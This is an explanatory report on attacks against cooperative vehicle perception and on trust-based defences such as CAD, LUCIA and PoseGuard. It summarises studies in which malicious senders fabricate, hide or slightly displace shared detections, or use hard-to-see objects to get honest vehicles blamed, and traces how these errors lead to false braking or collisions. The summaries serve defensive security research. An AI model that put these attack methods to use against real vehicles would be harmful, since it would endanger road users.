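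Starting reputations also affect which sender gets blamed. When the car and the roadside unit disagree about a cell, each one's trust for that cell is its share of their combined reputation. The car starts with a reputation of 0.7 and the unit with 0.5, so in a dispute at the start, the car's trust would be 0.7/1.2 = 0.58 and the unit's would be 0.42. Reputation grows only when trust is above 0.55, so the car would gain reputation and the unit would lose it, whichever was right. Ecker blinded only the roadside unit, so the test doesn't show what happens when the sender with the higher reputation is wrong.

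When only one sender can measure a cell, it loses reputation even though no other sender disputes its report. The model sets the sender's trust for that cell to 0.5, below the 0.55 needed for its reputation to grow. In the test without glare, the roadside unit's reputation fell while it was correctly reporting the car that the building hid from the other camera.

### When one vehicle is always the most unusual

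LUCIA, the defence in Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, reduces a sender's influence instead of excluding it. It compresses each vehicle's feature map, measures its difference from every other vehicle's map and adds up the differences. If *d* is a vehicle's total difference, then

trust = 1 − exp(*d*) / sum of exp(*d*) over all vehicles

LUCIA uses these scores to adjust each vehicle's weight in the fusion network. For example, if three vehicles would otherwise have equal weights and their trust scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the new weights are 45%, 45% and 10%. This example leaves out an earlier step in which LUCIA also scales the values the network uses to calculate the weights.

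The fractions in the formula always add up to 1, so the formula distributes the same total distrust even when every vehicle is honest. Suppose A, B and C have similar views and differ from one another by 1, while D has a view down a side street and differs from each of them by 3. Their total differences are 5, 5, 5 and 9. Trust is 0.98 for A, B and C but only 0.05 for D, although all four are honest.

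Wang and colleagues report that LUCIA detected every attacker and flagged no honest vehicle, but their tests included an attacker that could draw distrust away from the honest vehicles. When testing SABER, Liu and colleagues found that LUCIA flagged 25% to 27% of honest senders before any attack began. That share fell to 0.07% when an attacker altered its whole feature map to hide three objects. This fits the formula, which assigns almost all the distrust to a conspicuous attacker. Two equally conspicuous attackers would split that distrust, so each would keep a trust of at least 0.5. This may partly explain why He and colleagues found similar LUCIA scores for honest and malicious senders in scenes with two attackers.

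Reducing an attacker's influence also can't make up for a missing view of an object. In one fusion network, LUCIA preserved the detection of the attacked object in 94% of frames when the ego vehicle had a direct view of it, but in only 53% when it did not. Wang and colleagues tested one attacker at a time, on simulated data.

### Making an honest vehicle look dishonest

An attacker can exploit disagreement between honest vehicles without sending any messages. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning*, published in May 2026, Liu and colleagues placed objects that LiDAR detects from some directions but tends to miss from others. When one honest vehicle misses the object and others report it, the defence flags the vehicle that missed it as dishonest.

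Liu and colleagues tested three objects in 430 simulated scenes from OPV2V, each ten frames long. The table shows how often each defence penalised the targeted honest vehicle, for the object and fusion system that gave the highest rate. The comparison column shows the rate with an ordinary car in place of the object, and the last column shows the rate with a mitigation called TrustReflect added.

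| Defence | Ordinary car | Test object | Test object with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| LUCIA | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| CAD | not reported | 50.8% | 0.5% |

The defences can't be ranked fairly by these rates because the study defines "penalised" differently for each one. MATE penalises the vehicle if its trust in the vehicle falls below a threshold by the end of the ten frames. LUCIA does so if it gives the vehicle a trust score below 0.1 in a frame, and MADE does so if it labels the vehicle malicious. For CAD, which compares maps of occupied space, the study counts any frame in which CAD reports a conflict at the object's position.

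With an ordinary car in the scene (the comparison column), LUCIA already penalised the honest vehicle in more than a third of frames, so the object added only about 21 percentage points, compared with 75 for MATE. On the real recordings in V2X-Real, the object raised MATE's rate from 27.8% to 55.2%. Noisy detections in those recordings caused more false penalties without an attack and interrupted the steady disagreement that the attack needs.

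AP fell by up to 6.0 points, but false blame can't explain all of this. The largest drop, from 80.8% to 74.8%, occurred with LUCIA and an object that raised the rate of false blame only from 31.7% to 32.9%. The object is hard to detect from some directions, so it can lower AP even if no vehicle is blamed. With MATE, the object that caused the 87.8% rate of false blame lowered AP by 4.2 points.

In smaller sets of scenes chosen to favour the attack, the blame rate reached 91% and the AP loss reached 13 points. Using stationary, full-size prototypes on a closed road, Liu and colleagues also confirmed that a real LiDAR could detect an object from one side and miss it from another. They did not test the whole attack in moving traffic.

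ROBOSAC rarely excluded the honest vehicle because it does not react strongly to one disputed object, which is also why it misses lies about a single object. A defence that does react strongly can catch a subtle lie, but an attacker can also more easily use it to get an honest vehicle excluded. Liu and colleagues call this a dilemma between sensitivity and attribution.

SABER reacts to this kind of dispute. If an object looks different from different sides, an honest vehicle that repeatedly misses it would produce the same evidence as a malicious one that omits it. Liu and colleagues did not test SABER on such objects.

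### Leaving disputed places out of the score

In TrustReflect, the mitigation proposed by Liu and colleagues, each vehicle runs the defence on its own perception before others judge it. It marks any place where its data would look suspicious as uncertain in its message. Receivers then ignore the vehicle's data about that place when they calculate trust and fuse detections. In the tests, a vehicle had to disagree with the majority about a place for two consecutive frames before marking it.

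This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%, depending on the defence and the object. It also reduced false blame in scenes without an attack. With an ordinary car, LUCIA's false-blame rate fell from 31.7% to 9.4% in one fusion network, and MADE's fell from 9.9% to 6.8%. AP improved with LUCIA, CAD and MADE but changed little with MATE, and sometimes fell slightly.

A malicious sender can't use the mark to insert a false object, because receivers also discard the marked data. But the sender can leave out a real car, mark the place as uncertain and avoid a penalty. SABER has the same gap when a sender falsely declares a place out of view. Liu and colleagues exclude this behaviour from their threat model.

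The mark can also make receivers ignore a correct report. An honest vehicle that detects a pedestrian the majority misses may mark that place as uncertain. TrustReflect then protects the vehicle's reputation but doesn't help the ego vehicle find the pedestrian.

### How many flagged senders are dishonest

A defence could realistically detect 90% of dishonest senders and flag 3% of honest ones. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports 91.5% and 3% for CAD in simulation, and SABER reached 90.3% and 3.5% for omitted objects.

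If one sender in 1,000 is dishonest, 100,000 senders include 100 dishonest ones and 99,900 honest ones. The defence flags 90 of the dishonest senders and 2,997 of the honest ones. The share of flagged senders that are dishonest is therefore

90 / (90 + 2,997) = 2.9%

The same defence looks far more reliable in a typical test, where one of about four vehicles is malicious.

| Dishonest senders | Share of flagged senders that are dishonest |
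|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9% |

The real proportion of dishonest senders is unknown. If it is one in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09% for half of the flagged senders to be dishonest.

Repeated flags help if they are independent. With the same figures, a second independent flag raises the probability that the sender is dishonest from 2.9% to 47%, and a third raises it to 96%. But a badly aligned sensor can cause the same disagreement at every junction, and low sun can cause it for as long as the car drives in the same direction. If a lasting fault makes every later flag certain, those flags provide no evidence of dishonesty. Independent evidence has to come from different witnesses, in different places and under different conditions.

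### Exclusion, lower weight and the way back

The calculation is a strong argument against revoking a certificate after one flag. If one sender in 1,000 is dishonest, that policy would remove 33 honest vehicles for every dishonest one. To judge an appeal fairly, the authority would need the disputed messages, the witnesses' positions and some record of the sensors' condition, so that it could tell glare or a misaligned sensor from a lie. Pseudonyms make this harder because the authority may be unable to connect flags from separate encounters.

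Ignoring a sender for a few seconds requires less evidence, since the ego vehicle has to protect itself immediately and even an honest sender may be inaccurate. But under Redmill and Srinivasan's permanent exclusion, an honest car can't recover after the glare has passed. SABER and CATS keep checking a distrusted sender's reports, so an honest vehicle can regain trust.

Excluding an honest vehicle reduces detection accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed one honest vehicle from every frame of ordinary scenes, with no attack and no test object, AP fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points across four fusion systems. With late fusion and PointPillars, for example, it fell from 85.8% to 75.4%. These figures are averages over whole scenes, and most objects in them were probably visible to other vehicles too.

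Lowering a vehicle's weight preserves more information than excluding it, but only if the fusion rule uses that information well. Suppose only the oncoming car detects the pedestrian behind the truck, and glare has reduced the car's trust score to 0.2. Under TruPercept's additive rule, a detection reported with full confidence gives the pedestrian a score of only 0.2. A receiver that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 would delete the pedestrian's box, just as if it had excluded the car.

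For the same report, subjective logic instead turns the oncoming car's complete belief into a belief of 0.2, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.8. The ego vehicle then has weak evidence of a pedestrian and no evidence that the road is empty. If it excludes the car altogether, uncertainty rises to 1 but disbelief stays at 0. A plain list of boxes can't express this because it has no entry for a place that no reliable source has seen.

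## From false detections to dangerous driving

A false box is dangerous if it changes how the ego vehicle drives. A false car ten metres ahead can make the ego vehicle brake hard, while one in a car park sixty metres away has no effect. Both can lower AP by the same amount.

### AP and collisions

For ordinary detectors, AP is still a fairly good guide to safety. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 LiDAR detectors in the same self-driving software on 36 busy routes in CARLA. Detectors with higher AP had fewer collisions, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect linear relationship). Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation to 0.955.

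In a different simulation, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.70 for AP, and 0.93 for a score that also measures whether each box covers the side of the object facing the ego vehicle. A box placed a metre too near for the car ahead has the same IoU as one placed a metre too far, but only the box that is too far makes the ego vehicle overestimate the gap.

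Sharing can cause this error. Liao and colleagues used recordings from a junction in Garching, Germany, where a car and roadside sensors observed the same traffic. With LiDAR alone, sharing raised AP from 57.0% to 67.5%. When they penalised boxes that were too far away, the gain almost disappeared, with scores of 55.1% without sharing and 55.8% with it. With LiDAR and cameras together, most of the gain remained (60.9% to 68.4%).

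Liao and colleagues use that last gain to estimate that sharing could cut collisions at a junction from 5.5 to 2.7 a year. The estimate is speculative, as they acknowledge, because they assumed a linear relationship between their score and collisions and chose its strength themselves. It also leaves out dishonest senders.

Both correlations come from detectors that make accidental errors. Those errors affect near and far objects alike, so a detector that makes more errors usually makes more dangerous ones too. A malicious sender can choose where to put a single false box, so the number of errors is a poor measure of the danger it creates.

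Some safety metrics also exclude hidden objects, for which sharing matters most. *Planning-aware AP*, from *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), counts only unoccluded objects that affect the car's plans. Liao and colleagues also excluded fully hidden objects in the Garching test. Neither evaluation would count the pedestrian behind the parked truck. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) assumes that the ego vehicle needs information about every potentially dangerous object around it, which suits shared detections better.

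### From boxes to brakes

After self-driving software tracks the fused boxes, a predictor usually estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses a path and speed that avoid those positions.

A false object has to last long enough for the tracker to accept it. Schreier and colleagues' software ignores boxes with a score below 0.3 and passes an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. The planner then treats the false object like any other. It also brakes for a vehicle that isn't in front of the car if that vehicle's predicted path crosses the car's.

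An object missing from the detections can lead to dangerous driving only if it stays missing for longer than the tracker can keep estimating its position without new detections. The planner may then treat an occupied lane as empty, as in the SABER paper's simulated left turn.

**A displaced object** is harder to filter out because a real object is there and the box is nearly right. Even a small position error can become a large prediction error. Say a car in the next lane is driving straight ahead, but its reported position drifts half a metre towards the ego vehicle's lane over 0.3 seconds. This looks like a sideways speed of 1.7 metres per second. If the predictor extends that movement over two seconds, it puts the car another 3.3 metres to the side, about the width of a lane. Trackers smooth out some of this drift.

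### False and missing cars in Apollo

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024), Zhang and colleagues followed false and missing objects through this process. The paper reports 211 traffic scenarios in its introduction and 300 simulated cases for each type of attack in its evaluation, so some scenarios may have supplied more than one case. Each case had three to five connected vehicles, one of them malicious, and a target less than 30 metres from the ego vehicle.

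The table shows how often the malicious sender succeeded. Adding a false car counted as a success if any fused box overlapped the chosen place, even slightly. Removing a real car counted only if no box overlapped it.

| Shared data | False car appears | Real car disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw point clouds | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The often-quoted success rate of over 86% applies to attacks on shared point clouds and feature maps. When vehicles share finished bounding boxes, as in the CPM and SDSM standards, a malicious sender can easily add a fake car but can almost never hide a real one that another vehicle sees, because the fused list still contains the honest vehicle's box. If only the malicious sender can see the car, it can hide the car by not reporting it.

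AP in the rest of the scene fell by less than 4 points in every one of these attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared them with an older attack that filled the scene with false boxes. It lowered AP by more than 60 points but succeeded at the chosen place in only 14% to 22% of cases. The older attack is therefore much less able to put a false car in a particular lane, although it looks far more harmful when measured by AP.

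For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues drove three connected Lincoln cars at Mcity, a closed test site in Michigan, and recorded eight five-second scenes. They applied the attacks to the recordings and used Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, to see how a car would respond, so the collisions were emulated.

In one scene, the ego vehicle was turning right on a green light. The shared data contained a false car whose path crossed the turn, and it appeared in 76% of frames. Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another scene, the ego vehicle was pulling out of a parking place while a real car approached from behind. That car was missing from the detections for the first 45 of 50 frames and appeared only half a second before the end, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision. All eight scenes ended in an unnecessary stop or a collision, as intended.

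### Free, occupied and unknown ground

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), which gives the ego vehicle a way to represent places that nobody has seen. Each vehicle divides the ground around it into three categories:

- **Occupied:** the outline of each group of laser points that rises above the road.
- **Free:** places where the laser reached the road surface and found nothing above it.
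- **Unknown:** places that the sensor can't see, or that are more than 50 metres away.

Each vehicle broadcasts its map, which takes about 10 kilobytes. At ten maps a second, this comes to 800 kilobits per second, almost twenty times as much as the shared boxes in the earlier bandwidth example.

The ego vehicle first adjusts the maps for movement so they all describe the same moment. If one vehicle marks a place as free and another marks it as occupied, CAD raises an alert and treats the place as unknown. The exception is a place the ego vehicle can see, where its own map takes priority.

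CAD then compares the merged map with the fused boxes. A box on ground marked free suggests a false object, and an occupied patch of road without a box suggests a missing one. A box on ground marked unknown does not trigger an alert.

Suppose a malicious sender reports a pedestrian behind the parked truck, in a place the ego vehicle's map shows as unknown. If an honest car can see that the ground there is free, CAD detects the contradiction. Otherwise, the place stays unknown and the false pedestrian passes the check. One honest car is enough to raise an alert, but not to show who is lying. Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote to identify the liar, which fails if honest vehicles are outnumbered.

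Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and 95.6% within 30 metres. They conclude that an attacker would rarely find a dangerous place that no honest vehicle can see. That may hold with several connected vehicles nearby, but the gaps would be larger with fewer. The gaps also tend to lie behind trucks and buildings, where the ego vehicle most needs help.

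The detailed results are less clear-cut than CAD's headline detection rate of 91.5% and false alarm rate of about 3%:

- For the individual attacks, the results table gives detection rates of 81% to 84%.
- With pedestrians instead of cars, the false alarm rate rose to about 14%, because small errors in the maps matter more for small objects.
- A malicious sender can create conflicts on purpose to make more of the merged map unknown. If this leaves only the ego vehicle's own map, the share of false and missing boxes that CAD detects falls by 7 to 14 percentage points.

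On the Mcity recordings, the alerts came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 metres in that time. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop, so the warning could be early enough on a dry road. The ego vehicle would still need to know whether to brake for a missing object or ignore a false one.

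### Displacements of half a metre

CAD is much less effective when a malicious sender moves a real object slightly instead of adding or removing one. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, limited the displacement to 0.5 metres per frame. If a 4-metre-long car appears half a metre to one side, its box covers only 2 square metres of free ground. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres because honest errors often cause them.

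The study used 102 simulated scenarios and 45 from real recordings, all with feature-map sharing and another vehicle close to the ego vehicle. The table gives the share of attacks each defence detected at a 5% false alarm rate, so flagging cases at random would catch 5% of attacks.

| Defence | Simulated data (OPV2V) | Real recordings (V2X-Real) |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 5.0–13.1% | 5.5–6.5% |
| LUCIA | 4.8–8.5% | 4.4% |
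| MADE | 6.8–7.5% | 5.5% |
| PoseGuard | 57.6–83.8% | 48.9–53.3% |

PoseGuard, the study's own defence, first selects the objects for which a small displacement might change the ego vehicle's plans. It then compares the fused box for each selected object with the box from the ego vehicle's own sensors. If the two disagree, it compares the vehicles' features at that object alone. A displacement affects less than 0.04% of the feature map, so defences that average over the map can barely detect it.

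The detection rates probably overstate how well PoseGuard would work in a car. Zhang and colleagues tested only the last of its three steps and assumed the first two had selected the right object. In single-frame tests on simulated data, the check also caught only 9% to 15% of a weaker form of the attack, which still often moved the object.

A 5% false alarm rate could also be a problem. If that rate applied to every check, a car that checked one object ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The comparison with the ego vehicle's own box should prevent some of these alarms, but the study does not measure how many.

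A displacement of only 0.5 metres per frame typically grew into a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, and then into an error of 3 to 5 metres in the predicted path. In 19% to 50% of the simulated scenarios, the other vehicle's predicted path came within 3 metres of the ego vehicle, close enough to trigger emergency braking. On the real recordings, the share was only 7% to 11%.

Those scenarios replayed recorded traffic, so the ego vehicle could not react. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran 22 more tests in CARLA in which it drove itself:

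- In 12 runs, a car in the next lane appeared to move into the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle braked on a clear road in nine of them. On average, it lost about half its speed within a second.
- In 10 runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane appeared to be outside it. The ego vehicle braked late in four of them, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

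PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs. The tests were few and run at low speeds, but they confirm that a displacement too small for most defences to catch can change how a car drives.

### Acting on an unverified report

The ego vehicle often has to act before it can verify a report. 5GAA's framework sets the trust a car needs before it brakes automatically, and a car could use different trust requirements for different actions.

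One rule lets a car slow down or take more care because of an unverified report, but not pull out, overtake or swerve into another lane because of it. For example, a car turning left waits until its own sensors can see the oncoming lane, even if shared detections show no traffic there. This protects the car when those detections omit an object.

Slowing down can also protect a hidden pedestrian. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 7 metres from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, only the slower car stops in time.

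A malicious sender can exploit this caution. The false car in the right-turn scene made Apollo stop, and repeated false reports could block a whole junction. The ego vehicle can limit the delay by creeping forward until its own sensors can check the reported location, but hard braking can cause a crash before any check is possible.

Suppose another car follows the ego vehicle at 50 km/h with a gap of 14 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the following car then brakes as hard as the ego vehicle, the gap shrinks by the change in speed multiplied by the reaction time. A full stop would shrink it by 21 metres, so the cars would collide. Slowing to 30 km/h would shrink it by only 8 metres. A car could therefore limit how hard it brakes in response to a report it can't check, and brake fully once its own sensors or other evidence confirm the danger.

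A car could **require a second witness**, accepting a shared detection only if another sender also reports it. This rule blocks a lone malicious sender, but it often blocks an honest one too. The table assumes that five cars can see behind the truck and that each is equally likely to have the equipment to share what it detects.

| Share of cars that can share detections | At least one witness | At least two witnesses |
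|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% |

If only 1% of cars can share detections, requiring a second car to confirm each one would make the ego vehicle ignore about 98% of the honest reports it could otherwise use. The rule becomes more practical as more cars get the equipment, though two coordinated senders can still satisfy it. When the ego vehicle cannot see the object itself, a sensible compromise would be to slow down if one car reports it and brake hard only if a second car confirms it.

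The ego vehicle could ignore shared data wherever its own sensors give a good enough view. This would have blocked many of the displacements in the May 2026 study, which involved objects near the ego vehicle. It would also lose little accuracy at close range, where Redmill and Srinivasan found that another car's data made boxes less precise. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that there is not yet a reliable way to decide when local sensing is sufficient without losing coverage of hidden objects.

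Ignoring all shared data after an alarm is simpler, but a malicious sender could then trigger alarms to make the ego vehicle discard honest reports along with false ones. The ego vehicle also needs a detector that doesn't depend on messages. Ostendorf and colleagues' network came to depend on them after training on perfect messages.

A car that falls back on its own sensors should also drive more slowly toward places it can't see, such as the area behind the truck, than toward places it can see to be empty.

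### Shared detections on the road today

Many vehicles already have radios for cooperative messages, but far fewer may share data about the objects they detect. According to Traffic Technology Today, a Toyota engineer said at a European conference in April 2026 that 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units were in use in Europe. Much of this equipment may send only a vehicle's own position and speed, or hazard warnings.

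Recent accounts of object sharing mostly describe demonstrations:

- On public roads, 5GAA and its members have demonstrated cars that use other vehicles' sensors and cameras to warn drivers at an obstructed junction. They have also shown junctions with cameras that share what they detect with vehicles and phones.
- Nissan, Subaru and Toyota showed systems that link cars with road infrastructure at a trade show in October 2026, as Chiang (2026), in *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving*, reports.
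- In Europe, deployment is still uneven and moving on from fragmented demonstrations, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Connected and Cooperative Automated Driving at the ITS European Congress 2026* (2026).

None of these accounts identifies a production car that broadcasts the objects it detects, or one that brakes automatically because of a shared detection. The 5GAA demonstration at the obstructed junction alerted the driver, who could then look for the danger. The industry is discussing automatic braking, and the agenda of the CAR 2 CAR (2025) forum lists a talk on using vehicle communications for emergency braking. A false report would be more dangerous in a car that brakes by itself, because no driver would check the road first.

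Exposure to false detections is likely to grow as more vehicles share data. 5GAA expects mass deployment of newer 5G radios, which let vehicles communicate directly, to begin between 2026 and 2029. The Toyota engineer also suggested that the 2029 test protocol of Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, could push manufacturers to adopt the technology.

The attacks by Zhang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues took place in simulations, on recorded data or on closed roads. None of these studies documents an attack with false shared detections on a public road. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because few cars may yet be exposed and an attack could easily go unrecorded. ETSI's misbehaviour reports still have no format designed for the messages that carry shared detections, and a driver whose car braked for a nonexistent object might blame a faulty sensor.

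Field data on honest errors is also scarce. An industry report was presented at the April conference, and its lead author said current pilots were too small and involved too few vehicles to show how these systems work in real conditions. Manufacturers may therefore have to choose trust thresholds before they know how often honest cars disagree in ordinary traffic. The Toyota engineer put a vehicle's life at 11 to 16 years, so a car sold in 2027 could still be using those thresholds around 2040 unless its software can be updated.
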